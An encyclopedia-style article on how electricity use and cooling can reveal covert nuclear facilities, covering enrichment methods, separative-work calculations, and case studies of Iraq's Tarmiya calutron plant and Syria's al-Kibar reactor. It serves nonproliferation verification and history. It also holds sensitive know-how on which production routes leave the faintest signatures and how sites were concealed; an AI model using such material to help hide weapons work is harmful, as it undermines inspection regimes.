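# Electric power and cooling as signs of hidden nuclear facilities and AI data centers

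## Electricity and heat in making bomb material

Governments, inspectors and independent analysts look for hidden industrial sites partly by their energy use. A plant that draws a lot of electricity needs a way to get rid of heat, and it needs either its own generators or power lines and a substation (a yard of transformers and switches that lowers the voltage for use). Much of this equipment stands outdoors, where satellites can photograph it even if inspectors are never let in. A signature is anything outsiders can observe about a facility that hints at what it does. Analysts have long used power and cooling as signatures of secret nuclear work, and they now consider them for AI data centers too, since computers also turn large amounts of electricity into heat.

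How useful these signs are depends first on how much electricity a facility uses and how much heat it gives off. Making enough material for one bomb in a year may take no more electricity than about twenty American homes use, or possibly as much as a small city uses, depending on the method.

### The two routes

A nuclear explosive needs fissile material, in practice highly enriched uranium or plutonium, whose atoms split readily enough to sustain a fast chain reaction. Producing this material is the hardest and most expensive part of making a weapon, as Zhang noted in *Uses of Commercial Satellite Imagery in FMCT Verification* (2000), a study of how to police a proposed ban on further production. A chart in *Technologies Underlying Weapons of Mass Destruction*, written by the Office of Technology Assessment for the US Congress in 1993, shows that production of both highly enriched uranium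 and plutonium starts with mined uranium.

Natural uranium is more than 99 percent uranium-238, according to the US Department of Energy, and only 0.7 percent uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain a chain reaction. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, to 3–5 percent for most power reactors and about 90 percent for weapons. The two isotopes are chemically identical, so an enrichment plant has to exploit a mass difference of a little over 1 percent. The World Nuclear Association's *Uranium Enrichment*, an industry reference page, describes the main ways of doing it:

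- A calutron sends a beam of uranium ions through a magnetic field. The heavier isotope swings through a slightly wider arc, and separate collectors catch the two streams. The United States made uranium for the Hiroshima bomb with calutrons and gave them up soon afterwards.
- Gaseous diffusion pumps uranium hexafluoride, a gas, against porous barriers that the lighter molecules cross slightly more often. One pass achieves very little. Reaching even reactor grade takes some 1,400 stages, each with its own compressor.
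- A gas centrifuge spins the same gas in a tall rotor at 50,000 to 70,000 revolutions a minute, which crowds the heavier molecules toward the wall. Each machine handles little gas but separates it far better, so a plant may need only 10 to 20 stages.

Plutonium is made in a reactor, where uranium-238 in the fuel absorbs a neutron and decays within days to plutonium-239. A reprocessing plant then dissolves the used fuel and extracts the plutonium chemically. Large reprocessing plants have a very long building and a tall stack, but Zhang found no evident thermal signature that commercial satellites could detect, so the heat worth looking for in plutonium production comes from the reactor.

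### Separative work

Enrichment plants measure their output in separative work units, or SWU, which count how much sorting a plant has done. If a plant takes in a mass F of feed and turns out a mass P of product and a mass W of waste (the "tails"), all in kilograms, the work is

SWU = P·V(x_P) + W·V(x_W) − F·V(x_F), where V(x) = (2x − 1) · ln[x / (1 − x)]

and x is the fraction of uranium-235 in each stream. For one kilogram of 90 percent uranium made from natural feed, with 0.3 percent uranium-235 left in the tails, the formula gives about 193 SWU. Some 25 kilograms, a common yardstick for one weapon, then takes about 4,800 SWU. Stripping the tails further raises the figure, and 5,000 is a fair round number.

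The SWU measures how much sorting a plant does, not how much energy it uses. The electricity needed to deliver 5,000 SWU can differ by a factor of fifty or more, depending on the machines. The 5,000 SWU figure is also for a plant that starts with natural uranium. A plant that starts with reactor-grade uranium needs much less, because most of the effort goes into the early stages, when there is a great mass of material to process.

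### Why the electricity comes out as heat

Energy that enters a building either leaves it or accumulates inside. Some factories ship part of it out in their product, as smelters do with the chemical energy stored in aluminium. Enriched uranium carries away almost none of the energy used to make it. At room temperature, the theoretical minimum energy for separating the isotopes in the roughly five tonnes of natural uranium needed for one bomb is less than one kilowatt-hour. Real plants use at least hundreds of thousands of kilowatt-hours, and the difference becomes heat in magnets, motors, pumps and gas. A computer hall also turns nearly all its electricity into heat, because the data it sends out holds almost none of the energy used to produce it.

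The link between electricity use and heat is clearest in gaseous diffusion. Compressing the gas heats it, so every stage needs a heat exchanger to remove that heat. Zhang estimated that more than 90 percent of a diffusion plant's electricity turns into compression heat. The plant cannot run without cooling towers or a nearby body of water to absorb it. The river, lake, air or ground that finally takes up the heat is called the heat sink.

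The water a plant needs for cooling follows from a short formula, which Kim, Jungwirth and colleagues (2016), in *Potential Signatures and the Means of Detecting a Hypothetical Ground Source Cooled Nuclear Reactor*, applied to small reactors:

water flow = heat / (density × heat capacity × temperature rise)

The flow of cooling water a plant needs, in cubic metres per second, is the heat it sheds, in watts, divided by the product of the water's density (about 1,000 kilograms per cubic metre), its heat capacity (about 4,200 joules to warm one kilogram by one degree Celsius) and its temperature rise between inlet and outlet. For a reactor of 30 megawatts thermal (MWt, a million watts of heat rather than electricity) and a rise of 10 °C, Kim and colleagues calculated a flow of 62,000 cubic metres a day, roughly 25 Olympic swimming pools.

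Doubling the temperature rise of the cooling water halves the flow needed, but the water still carries away the same amount of heat. Cooling towers reduce water use much further by evaporating some of the water. If evaporation removed all the heat from that 30 MWt reactor, about 1,000 cubic metres of water a day would be enough, and the vapor would leave as a plume.

### One bomb a year, by each method

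The best-documented modern calutron plant is Tarmiya, which Iraq was building north of Baghdad when the 1991 Gulf War began. Davis and Kay, who worked there as inspectors, reported in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* that the plant had a 175-megawatt substation and was designed to produce 15 to 30 kilograms of highly enriched uranium a year, enough for one or two bombs. The 175 megawatts is the substation's capacity. No one recorded the plant drawing that much, and only 8 of a planned 70 separators were running when the bombing started.

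A finished Tarmiya may have needed much less power than that ceiling. By the World Nuclear Association's rule of thumb, calutrons use about ten times as much energy as diffusion, or only 14 megawatts for 5,000 SWU. Substations have spare capacity and the rule is rough, but a gap of twelve to one is large. Because the plant never reached full output, its actual power use cannot show which figure is closer.

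The estimate for diffusion is firmer. In *Monitoring Large Enrichment Plants Using Thermal Imagery from Commercial Satellites*, Bernstein (2001) used 2,400 kilowatt-hours per SWU. At that rate, producing 5,000 SWU a year takes 12 gigawatt-hours, or an average of about 1.4 megawatts. Bernstein assumed centrifuges need about a tenth as much, or about 0.14 megawatts.

That tenth is now out of date. The World Nuclear Association gives 40 to 50 kilowatt-hours per SWU for centrifuges, which lowers the power needed for one bomb's worth to 0.02–0.03 megawatts. *Managing the facilities life cycle*, a page by the operator Orano, gives 50 megawatts for the centrifuge plant at Tricastin in southern France, compared with 2,500 for the diffusion plant it replaced. Spread over the new plant's 7.5 million SWU a year, 50 megawatts comes to about 58 kilowatt-hours per SWU, close to the Association's range.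 The new plant also takes no cooling water from the Rhône.

A plutonium reactor makes roughly one gram of plutonium per megawatt-day of heat, the figure Kim and colleagues used. A reactor running at 25 MWt, the size often estimated for Syria's reactor at al-Kibar, would make about 25 grams a day and take about 320 days to make eight kilograms, the usual yardstick for one plutonium weapon.

| Method | Electricity per SWU | Average power for about one bomb a year | Cooling water a day, if warmed by 10 °C |
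|---|---|---|---|
| Calutrons (Tarmiya, designed for one or two bombs) | not measured | up to 175 MW (substation capacity, not load) | up to 360,000 m³ |
| Gaseous diffusion | 2,400 kWh | 1.4 MW | 2,800 m³ |
| Gas centrifuges, older figure | 240 kWh | 0.14 MW | 280 m³ |
| Gas centrifuges, recent plants | 40–50 kWh | 0.02–0.03 MW | about 50 m³ |
| Plutonium reactor | does not apply | 25 MW of heat | 52,000 m³ |

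Real diffusion plants are usually far bigger than the one in the table. A cascade needs thousands of stages to reach weapons grade, however little it produces, so nobody builds one to make a single bomb a year. By Zhang's figures, the American plant at Portsmouth, Ohio, had about 4,000 stages and drew some 2,260 megawatts at full capacity, more than 1,600 times the amount in the table. China's plant at Lanzhou was much smaller. Zhang cited estimates of 10,000 to 50,000 SWU a year for its early period, two to ten times the output in the table, and about 300,000 later, for which he calculated a power draw of 86 megawatts. The World Nuclear Association repeats an estimate that enrichment used 7 percent of all US electricity at the height of the Cold War.

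Better enrichment machines have cut the electricity needed per SWU about fiftyfold, and the last large diffusion plant, at Paducah in Kentucky, closed in 2013. Reactor designers cannot make a comparable cut in the heat produced per kilogram of plutonium, because each fission releases a nearly fixed amount of energy along with two or three neutrons. One of those neutrons has to keep the chain reaction going, and only some of the others end up making plutonium. A reactor that makes eight kilograms of plutonium must therefore shed about 8,000 megawatt-days of heat, though its builders can choose where to release it.

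The route that uses the least electricity is also the hardest to detect. Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, argued that a basic centrifuge plant able to make enough material for one bomb a year could run on a single diesel generator, and that centrifuges make a secret program "enormously difficult" to detect.

### What an outsider might see

Energy use can leave visible signs at each stage of its path through a site. Where power enters, there may be high-voltage lines, a substation, or a power station close by. A site without a strong grid connection may have generators, fuel tanks and regular fuel deliveries. Transformers, pump houses and large pipes are closer to the process. Signs of heat leaving the site include cooling towers and their plumes, ponds, water intakes and outfalls, warm water in a river, and roofs warmer than their surroundings.

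Large diffusion plants have nearly all of the common features that Zhang lists from declassified spy-satellite pictures of Chinese and Russian plants. These include several very large buildings with roof vents, cooling towers or a river, a fossil-fuel power station nearby, high-voltage lines and a big switchyard. Centrifuge plants can do without most of these features. They use so little power for their size that they need no cooling towers.

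A reactor built only to make plutonium gives off a great deal of heat but sends no electricity to the grid. Zhang therefore included the absence of high-tension lines and of coal, oil or gas stores among the signs of a production reactor, along with the presence of a cooling system, a tall narrow stack and a railway track. Most of the reactor's machinery is inside a building, but Kim and colleagues pointed out that the parts of the cooling loop connected directly to the heat sink are often the most exposed to view.

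### Three uses of a signature

Observers want different things from these signs, and a sign that is excellent for one purpose can be nearly worthless for another.

The hardest task is finding a site that nobody outside knew about, because the searcher has to distinguish it from all the ordinary factories, farms and warehouses in a country. A load of 1.4 megawatts is unremarkable in any industrial district, and one of 0.03 megawatts is too small to stand out. Large structures are easier to spot, and they can be visible before a plant starts operating. American satellites photographed four finished cooling towers and two more under construction at China's Jiuquan plutonium reactor in October 1965, about a year before it started up. Even so, Zhang expected analysts to need other information to narrow the search, and saw imagery mainly as a way to choose targets for inspectors.

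Electrical supply can also help analysts work out what a known site does. The amount of power matters, and so does whether it fits the other evidence at the site. At Tarmiya, the scale and layout of the electrical supply helped inspectors identify the main building as a calutron hall. During the war, the site had been considered a possible centrifuge or missile plant. A large substation alone would have been consistent with many kinds of heavy industry.

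The remaining purpose is to tell whether a plant is running. Plumes, warm water and warm roofs are good evidence of this because they fade after the machines stop, while substations and cooling towers are poor evidence because they look much the same whether or not they are in use. Production is also slow enough for a satellite that passes every few days to catch it. A reactor must irradiate its fuel for at least several weeks to make a useful concentration of plutonium, and a diffusion plant making weapons-grade uranium takes two to three months just to reach steady operation.

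Bernstein tested thermal imaging on the Portsmouth diffusion plant and concluded that it could very likely show that a large plant of this kind was operating, in clear weather and for most of the year. Steam rises from the cooling towers in both of his main images, which date from February 1991, when the plant was set up to make weapons-grade uranium, and March 1994, when it was making reactor fuel.

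## Iraq's calutron plants and their power supply

In the late 1980s Iraq secretly built two large plants to enrich uranium with calutrons, one at Tarmiya, on the Tigris north of Baghdad, and a copy at Ash Sharqat, farther north. Calutrons use far more electricity than other enrichment methods, so these plants should have been among the easiest to recognize by their power supply, but no government is on record as having recognized either before the 1991 Gulf War. UN inspectors worked out Tarmiya's purpose only after the war, and its electrical equipment was one of their best clues.

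### Why calutrons use so much power

A calutron uses electricity to power its magnet, accelerate ions through a high voltage, and pump air out of its chamber so that the ion beam does not scatter. The magnet has to hold a strong field across a space wide enough for the beam to curve through, and the current heats the magnet's coils. All of this equipment has to run for as long as the machine is collecting uranium, and each machine collects very little. Tarmiya's intended output of highly enriched uranium averages roughly a gram a day for each of its 70 planned separators. A plant therefore needs many machines, a large power supply, and enough cooling to carry the heat away.

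### The supply at Tarmiya

Davis and Kay traced the supply from the grid to the machines. A major substation several kilometers away fed the site through an underground 30-kilovolt line. More underground cables ran from the plant's own 175-megawatt substation to two transformer buildings, one on each side of the main process hall. The hall, which the inspectors called building 33, measured about 80 by 120 meters. The side buildings held about 130 one-megawatt transformers, lined up behind identical doors, which fed the switchgear in the hall. A smaller hall, which Iraq meant to use for the last stage of enrichment, had a similar layout and its own transformer building, with 25 transformers of one to two megawatts.

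The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, ran the nuclear inspections in Iraq after the war. The IAEA's *Rapport global sur les deux premières inspections des capacités nucléaires de l'Iraq* (1991) gives more than 100 megawatts for the main hall and about 40 for the smaller one. These figures fit the transformer counts. The transformers for both halls total between 155 and 180 megawatts, about what a 175-megawatt substation could feed. The match is weaker evidence than it would be if the article and the report were independent, because Kay led most of the second inspection and Davis also inspected sites in Iraq.

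The reported voltage of the incoming line, 30 kilovolts, is harder to accept. Carrying 175 megawatts at that voltage takes about 3,400 amperes (the power divided by the voltage and the square root of three, since the grid uses three-phase current). An ordinary underground circuit carries roughly 1,000 amperes at most, or about 50 megawatts at 30 kilovolts. Either Iraq laid several circuits side by side, the line ran at a higher voltage than Davis and Kay reported, or it could not have supplied the finished plant at full load. At 132 kilovolts, a common transmission voltage, about 770 amperes would have been enough.

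Other accounts do not settle the matter. The Federation of American Scientists, which tracks weapons programs, also gives 30 kilovolts but describes a 150-megawatt substation several kilometers away and none on the site. Carrying 150 megawatts at that voltage would still mean a current of about 2,900 amperes. The IAEA's report on the first two inspections does not give the line's voltage.

One circuit could easily have supplied the plant as it stood when the war began. According to the IAEA's *Rapport sur la quatrième inspection effectuée en Iraq par l'AIEA* (1991), Iraq said that it started up eight separators between February and September 1990 and that they were available on average only 15 percent of the time. The transformer capacity was nearly 2 megawatts for each of the 70 planned separators, so even if all eight drew their full share at once, they used about 15 megawatts, less than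 a tenth of what the substation could deliver. Anyone who measured Tarmiya's consumption in 1990 would have found a medium-sized industrial load, much less conspicuous than the plant's electrical equipment.

### The twin plant at Ash Sharqat

In 1987 Iraq hired a Yugoslav firm to build Tarmiya to Iraqi specifications, according to *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons* (Albright 1997), a history by a physicist who took part in the inspections. Later that year Iraq decided to build a replica at Ash Sharqat, and the Iraqis built it themselves from the Yugoslav firm's plans.

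Accounts of the replica's purpose differ slightly. Albright wrote that Iraq first planned to start both plants at about the same time, and later decided to finish Tarmiya before bringing Ash Sharqat into operation. Iraq told the United Nations in August 1991 that it had originally conceived the site as a replacement for Tarmiya. The Iraq Survey Group, the team that searched Iraq for weapons programs after the 2003 invasion, said the site was meant both to replace Tarmiya if that plant were put out of action and to raise output when needed. Accounts of the location also differ. Davis and Kay put Ash Sharqat 500 kilometers from Tarmiya, while Albright put it about 200 kilometers northwest of Baghdad, which is much closer to the town's real position.

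Construction at Ash Sharqat was due to finish in late 1990, and the building would have stood idle until separators arrived in the mid-1990s. It already had much of its electrical equipment. By the time of the fourth inspection, in July and August 1991, Iraq had removed transformers, switchgear, air-handling equipment and chillers from both plants, saying that it would use them elsewhere in the economy. From the outside, Ash Sharqat therefore looked much like a heavy electricity user years before it was due to become one. Photographs could have revealed this, but measurements of its electrical load or heat would not have.

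During the war, military analysts saw in imagery that the buildings at Ash Sharqat were identical to those at Tarmiya, which they already considered important. They did not need to know what either plant made to see the match, and coalition aircraft bombed both sites.

### How inspectors identified the plants

When the war started in January 1991, analysts listed Tarmiya as a possible centrifuge plant or missile factory. It does not seem to have been a priority. An American plane diverted from another mission hit the largest building with a few rockets, and reconnaissance then showed hundreds of people hurrying to remove equipment from it. Davis and Kay wrote that this reaction confirmed the site's importance, and large air raids followed.

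In April the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to declare its nuclear facilities and let the IAEA inspect them. Iraq's declarations did not mention an enrichment program. Thorne (1992), a former member of the agency's team, recalled in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* that one of the inspectors' first aims was to trace a suspected centrifuge program. Before the war the agency had known only what it saw on its twice-yearly visits to Tuwaitha, Iraq's declared nuclear research center, where the facilities it inspected took up little more than a quarter of the site.

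The IAEA went to Tarmiya on 20 May, at short notice, because the UN Special Commission, which oversaw Iraq's disarmament, had put the site on its list. Iraq said that the plant made transformers. The inspectors could rule out centrifuges and missiles. Most of the process equipment was gone, but they could still see the electrical equipment. Thorne called it very important that they had seen a "huge electrical load" and many identical distribution cabinets, because neither fitted a transformer factory. The inspectors also found it odd that buildings with an exceptionally powerful electricity supply stood next to buildings fitted out for large-scale chemical processing.

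They did not yet know the answer. It came over the following weeks from several directions:

- During the first inspection an Iraqi defector fled the country. He said that he had been an electrical engineer on a huge calutron project.
- In May and early June, reconnaissance showed Iraqis repeatedly burying, digging up and moving large metal discs near Tuwaitha and Tarmiya. More than 20 of these were on trucks, and another 50 to 80 trucks carried crates under tarpaulins.
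- Veterans of the American wartime calutron program studied the photographs that the first team had taken of Tarmiya's buildings.

A second team went back to Tarmiya on 24 June and this time identified it as a calutron site. According to the IAEA's report, the team based this conclusion on the unusual electrical and cooling equipment in the two process halls, and the chemical buildings around them supported it. The main hall also had purified, chilled water, heavy cranes, and two long platforms with room for about 100 separators. It had none of the coil-winding and metal-forming equipment that a transformer factory would need.

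Davis and Kay credited the power supply and the layout with suggesting the hall's purpose. In Thorne's chronology, the power supply showed on 20 May that Iraq's explanation was wrong, but the inspectors could not tell which explanation was right until they had the defector's account and the advice of people who had worked with calutrons.

Iraq was still moving the physical evidence. On 23 June Iraqi guards kept the inspectors out of a military site at Abu Ghraib, where they could photograph crates only through the fence. When the guards let them in three days later, the site was empty. On 28 June the team arrived unannounced at a military transport compound at Fallujah. The guards again refused entry but let some inspectors climb a water tower, from which they saw about 100 trucks leaving by a back gate. Other inspectors drove 30 kilometers around the compound, caught up with the convoy and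 photographed it, although Iraqi security men fired on them. The discs on the trucks were parts of calutron magnets. A complete magnet with its coil was about 5.5 meters across and weighed more than 50 tons.

Under growing pressure from the Security Council, Iraq declared its enrichment programs, including the calutrons, on 7 July. Thorne wrote that Iraq had buried most of the equipment at sites around the desert, and that it had tried to destroy some of the magnets with explosives but that the metal was too thick.

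The inspectors had also been comparing power supplies at smaller sites. Building 80 at Tuwaitha had a supply of 7.4 megawatts. Iraq said that scientists there worked on plasma physics, ion sources and magnets, and that a cyclotron would follow. Iraq's account was close enough to the truth to explain some heavy equipment, but the IAEA found more power and cooling than the stated work needed. Iraq then leveled the building between the first and second visits. The inspectors suspected that it had housed about five experimental separators.

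At Al Hamath, a nearby workshop, Iraqi officials described two tall halls first as a truck maintenance shop and then as a machine shop. The site had a power supply of a little over one megawatt and a sizable plant for purifying and cooling water, and one of its overhead cranes was strongly magnetized. The inspectors thought the power supply was too large for either kind of shop but too small for separating uranium, so they inferred that Al Hamath was a place to test magnets.

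The inspectors could not tell from the power supply whether Tarmiya had been running. Iraq had stripped the hall and removed the machines before the inspectors arrived. The report that correctly identified Tarmiya as a calutron site concluded that it had never operated and was still 6 to 18 months from being able to. A month later, the agency reported that eight separators had worked there.

### Why the supply did not give Tarmiya away

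The main accounts of the discovery, by Davis and Kay, Thorne and the IAEA, do not mention any intelligence agency noticing Tarmiya's power supply before 1991. A centrifuge plant making enough uranium for one bomb a year needs well under a megawatt, so an analyst who knew that Tarmiya had more than 100 megawatts of transformers should have doubted that it was a centrifuge plant. The wartime guesses suggest that nobody had made this inference. Intelligence files could still show that someone had seen the substation and classified it as ordinary industry.

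Buried cables are part of the explanation, because they left no line of pylons for an analyst to follow to the plant. Syria later buried the power lines at its reactor site as well. The Federation of American Scientists wrote that Tarmiya had "no visible electrical capacity", which is hard to reconcile with Davis and Kay's account of a 175-megawatt substation on the site unless much of the equipment was indoors. The transformers beside the main hall were indoors, but in unusual buildings, one of which had 64 doors. Iraq may not have buried the cables to deceive anyone, since many industrial sites put them underground. Its wish for secrecy shows more clearly in the plant's air filters, which the IAEA thought were there partly to stop traces of processed uranium from escaping.

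Davis and Kay wrote that Iraq had abundant, cheap electricity, including a very large hydroelectric capacity that was idle much of the time. Iraq could therefore run a calutron plant without building a power station next to it. Analysts had learned to look for such stations as one sign of a diffusion plant. Cheap power may also have made calutrons look better to Iraq than they did to outsiders. The IAEA counted heavy energy use among their main drawbacks, but Albright's summary of Iraq's 1981 evaluation lists only long development, high cost, heavy labor and wasteful use of uranium.

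Tarmiya also lacked the fences and air defenses that analysts might expect around a secret weapons plant. Inspectors later learned that it didn't need its own because it stood inside a large military exclusion zone. The lack of defenses may have made the site look less important before the war, but it does not explain why analysts who were already suspicious of Tarmiya still misjudged what it produced.

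That mistake reflected experts' low opinion of calutrons. Gsponer and Hurni's *Iraq's calutrons* (1995) cites a well-regarded 1983 book on enrichment and proliferation that called the calutron "no longer a viable process". The United States had abandoned calutrons as soon as it had something better, and most specialists assumed that any other country would do the same. Davis and Kay called the failure to consider calutrons a major intelligence error that the IAEA and independent experts had shared. Even after the inspectors began to understand Tarmiya, some specialists found it hard to believe that Iraq had relied so heavily on such an unpromising method.

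Specialists had judged calutrons by their performance in the 1940s. Iraq started from declassified American reports and added computer controls and better engineering. It expected its machines to be available more than half the time, but the first eight fell far short of that. Thorne thought that computers and accelerator technology could transform the process where low cost was not a main aim, and he urged people working to prevent nuclear proliferation not to rule out any possibility.

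The same assumption shaped export controls, which concentrated on centrifuge parts and other equipment that governments considered dangerous, so Iraq could openly buy most of what it needed for calutrons. The country's power utility, the Iraqi State Electric Establishment, ordered the iron for the magnets from a European foundry as rough castings, in shapes that would not arouse suspicion, and Iraqi factories did the final machining. By contrast, Iraq dropped gaseous diffusion partly because it feared that the purchases it required would attract attention.

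This is the most convincing explanation because it accounts for both the wartime misreading and the silence before the war. Buried lines and spare hydropower made the power supply less visible, but even in full view, a large supply suggests calutrons only to someone who thinks a country might still build them.

### Could so large a program have gone unseen?

Gsponer and Hurni did not believe that Western intelligence had missed Iraq's nuclear program. They suggested that Western governments had known much more than they admitted, and had let the program grow until it could justify the use of force. By their estimate, it involved more than 10 billion dollars and at least 10,000 people, and they pointed out that every analysis had concluded that an industrial calutron plant would be very hard to hide. They also found it suspicious that two of the most important discoveries of 1991 were attributed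 to defectors. President George H. W. Bush had spoken of Iraq's nuclear ambitions before the war and named them as a target when the bombing began.

Gsponer had a personal reason for his doubts. In 1979 he was a physicist at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, when an Iraqi engineer asked a colleague detailed questions about the construction of an unusual large magnet. According to *The origin of Iraq's nuclear weapons program* (Erkman, Gsponer and colleagues, 2008), Gsponer concluded that Iraq was interested in calutrons and left CERN to work on disarmament. He found it hard to believe that only he and a few others had known, and said that Western intelligence agencies "must have known".

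Some of this evidence does not fully support the argument. Western governments knew that Iraq wanted a bomb, and they had caught it trying to buy high-precision timing devices. The analyst David Albright and the journalist Mark Hibbs wrote, in two accounts quoted by Gsponer and Hurni, that these governments also knew Iraq was trying to enrich uranium, but that intelligence agencies had concentrated on centrifuges and "missed the calutron effort completely". Iraq also had highly enriched reactor fuel, which the IAEA inspected regularly. A president could have warned about an Iraqi bomb on any of these grounds without knowing about Tarmiya.

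The question about the magnet is also largely inconclusive. It pointed to an interest in calutrons eight years before Iraq signed the contract for Tarmiya, but Iraq did not adopt the CERN magnet design. Gsponer and Hurni acknowledged that Gsponer, for safety's sake, had never named Iraq in his publications. When he heard claims before the war that Iraq was working on a bomb, he assumed that it could not have got far, because otherwise people would have known about it for a long time. The news of the calutrons in 1991 shocked him.

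The conduct of the war is better evidence that the agencies did not know. If American planners had known that Tarmiya was Iraq's main enrichment plant, they probably would not have left its largest building to an aircraft diverted from another target. They also missed a plant south of Baghdad where Iraq intended to manufacture centrifuges, even though the agencies had been looking for Iraq's centrifuge program. The IAEA reported that the complex had not been attacked or previously known to be a nuclear site.

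The inspectors' first visit to Tarmiya suggests that they did not depend entirely on the defector. Because they were next to the equipment, they could see that the electrical load did not match Iraq's story. The defector's account gave them the explanation sooner, but they had already noted the inconsistency.

Gsponer and Hurni's claim that leads were not followed is better supported. They quoted a more cautious assessment from Albright in 1993 that Western governments had not pursued leads aggressively during the 1980s and had known enough before Iraq invaded Kuwait to justify some kind of intervention. Davis and Kay also thought that American support for Iraq in its war with Iran might have helped the program. They left open whether Iraq's purchases of vacuum equipment, electronics and machine tools, which were legal but in quantities suited to a factory, should have raised questions. The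 Yugoslav builders of Tarmiya had also seen its unusual power supply, but a construction firm had no particular reason to connect it with uranium.

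## River cooling at Syria's al-Kibar

Syria secretly built a plutonium-production reactor at al-Kibar, in the country's eastern desert near the Euphrates. Israel bombed it on 6 September 2007, before it had started up. A reactor of this kind needs far less electricity than Iraq's calutron plants did, but it gives off a great deal of heat, which Syria planned to put into the river. Because the reactor never ran, it never warmed the river, and analysts had to judge the site by its pumps and pipes.

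### How the heat would have reached the river

The reactor was designed to use natural uranium fuel inside a large stack of graphite. Graphite slows neutrons, which lets uranium sustain a chain reaction without enrichment. Carbon dioxide blown through channels in the graphite would have carried heat from the fuel to two heat exchangers, which, according to The Jerusalem Post, were in heavy cement-walled chambers outside the core. There, heat would have passed through metal walls from the gas to cold river water without the two mixing. The gas would then have returned to the core, and the warmed water to the Euphrates.

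Al-Kibar closely resembled North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon, which had a tall, thin stack for venting carbon dioxide and a cooling tower that North Korea blew up in June 2008. Al-Kibar had neither. In *Syria's Short Stack*, the physicist Acton (2008) explained that it didn't need a tower because a plant beside a large river can discharge its hot water into the river. Cooling towers save water, but the Euphrates gave al-Kibar plenty.

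The lack of a cooling tower was therefore weak evidence of concealment, because ordinary riverside power stations often lack one too. It was also weak evidence against a reactor. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2011), a report to its governing board, noted that some known reactors of this type have no cooling towers.

The same report estimated the reactor's output at 25 MWt, or possibly more. By the cooling formula given earlier, if the water warmed by 10 °C on its way through, the pumps had to deliver about 0.6 cubic meters a second:

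25,000,000 W / (1,000 kg/m³ × 4,200 J/kg·°C × 10 °C) ≈ 0.6 m³/s

The same formula gives the warming of the whole river if the river's flow replaces the pipe's. In 1987 Turkey agreed to let a yearly average of more than 500 cubic meters a second cross the border into Syria. At that flow, 25 MWt of heat would warm the fully mixed river by about 0.01 °C. Less water reaches al-Kibar because Syria irrigates fields upstream and loses water to evaporation from its reservoirs, but even at 100 cubic meters a second the rise would be only 0.06 °C, much less than a river's temperature normally changes in a day.

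The effect would have been larger close to the outlet. The discharged water would have started 10 °C warmer than the river, and the difference would have fallen to 1 °C once it had mixed with nine times its own volume of river water. Thermal images can show such warm patches at some working reactors, but al-Kibar never produced one.

Some specialists thought in 2008 that the reactor was smaller than Yongbyon's. Jeffrey Lewis described differences he saw in the photographs of the core in *Just How Big Was Al Kibar Again?* (2008), published on Arms Control Wonk, the blog he founded. Lewis reported in *Hayden Sticks to Al Kibar Size Estimate* that Michael Hayden, then director of the CIA, disagreed and said the reactors were similar in size. The Jerusalem Post put the reactor's power at 20 megawatts. That would lower the flow of cooling water from 0.6 to about 0.5 cubic meters a second, which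 makes little difference to what an observer might see.

### What Syria built

David Albright and Paul Brannan of the Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, were the first to describe the site publicly. After the raid, they searched commercial satellite images of the Euphrates valley for a possible target. *Suspect Reactor Construction Site in Eastern Syria* (Albright and Brannan 2007), published that October, includes an image from 10 August 2007 that shows a tall, square building about 780 meters from the river. Its sides are about 47 meters long, close to the length of those of the reactor building at Yongbyon. What looks like a pump station is on the riverbank directly west of the building.

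IAEA inspectors saw more of the water system when Syria let them visit for a day in June 2008. Israel had destroyed the building and Syria had cleared the wreckage, but the pumps were intact, and the inspectors watched all of them running. Water came from a pump house on the river and passed through a second pump house on the site. Before the bombing, pipes could carry river water to the building, and another pipe ran from the building back to the Euphrates, downstream of the intake, so the outgoing warm water would not have been drawn straight back in.

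The site also had buried high-voltage cables and transformer equipment. Much of the electricity would have gone into moving water, because the building stood about 60 meters above the river pump house. Lifting 0.6 cubic meters of water a second to that height takes about 350 kilowatts, or roughly half a megawatt with normal losses in pumps and pipes. That agrees with the IAEA's judgment that the pumps' load was a significant fraction of all the power such a reactor needs. Half a megawatt is about twenty times what a modern centrifuge plant would use to make one bomb's worth of uranium a year, but is ordinary for a pumping station.

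Albright and Brannan described the concealment more fully in May 2008, after American officials briefed them. *Extensive Camouflage Dupes Experts*, a Military.com post, reproduces a *Washington Post* summary of their findings. The building looked small and shallow from the air but apparently stood over chambers tens of meters deep, big enough for the reactor, pools for used fuel and a reserve water tank. Electrical lines seemed to run in trenches, and an underground system discharged the cooling water into the river.

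Other changes hid the building's resemblance to Yongbyon. Syria added walls and a false roof and placed air intakes along one wall. American officials quoted by Albright and Brannan said a pipe or short stack could have come up through the roof once the reactor was running. Before he saw the American evidence, Acton had argued that the building, if it was a reactor, could not be close to completion. He later admitted that the missing stack had misled him.

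Some of this may not have been meant to deceive. Engineers bury water pipes for ordinary reasons, and the return line had to reach the river. The false roof is much harder to explain innocently. A buried pipe is hidden only once the trench is filled, so a satellite that passes over during the digging can photograph the whole route.

### How much the pipes helped

In a September 2008 speech published by the CIA, *Director's Remarks at the Los Angeles World Affairs Council*, Hayden (2008) said that analysts had already marked the building on imagery as a suspicious target. A foreign partner's report then identified it as a reactor similar to one in North Korea. Hayden added that the CIA would soon have reached the same conclusion without that report. He said there would have been little doubt once Syria laid pipes for a "massive cooling system" to the Euphrates in the spring of 2007.

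This is a claim about what would have happened, since the partner's report came first and the CIA never had to identify the reactor from the pipes alone. Once analysts knew what the building was supposed to be, they were bound to find the pipes more convincing. Hayden also had a reason to present the case as a success, because the CIA had badly misjudged Iraq's weapons a few years before. Lewis reproduced the passage in Arms Control Wonk's *Hayden on Al Kibar* (2008) and wrote that he was "inherently suspicious of such accounts."

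*The Destruction of Al-Kibar* (Oleson, 2019), a later history based on books and press reports, makes the pipes look less decisive. American satellites had photographed the large building by 2006, but analysts did not connect it with nuclear work. Newer images then showed a cooling station by the river, linked to the building. Oleson lists this among the evidence that had accumulated while the analysis was still inconclusive. According to Oleson, the doubt ended in March 2007, when agents of the Israeli intelligence service Mossad copied the computer of the head of Syria's atomic energy commission. It held nearly three dozen photographs of the building at various stages of construction, some showing North Korean workers.

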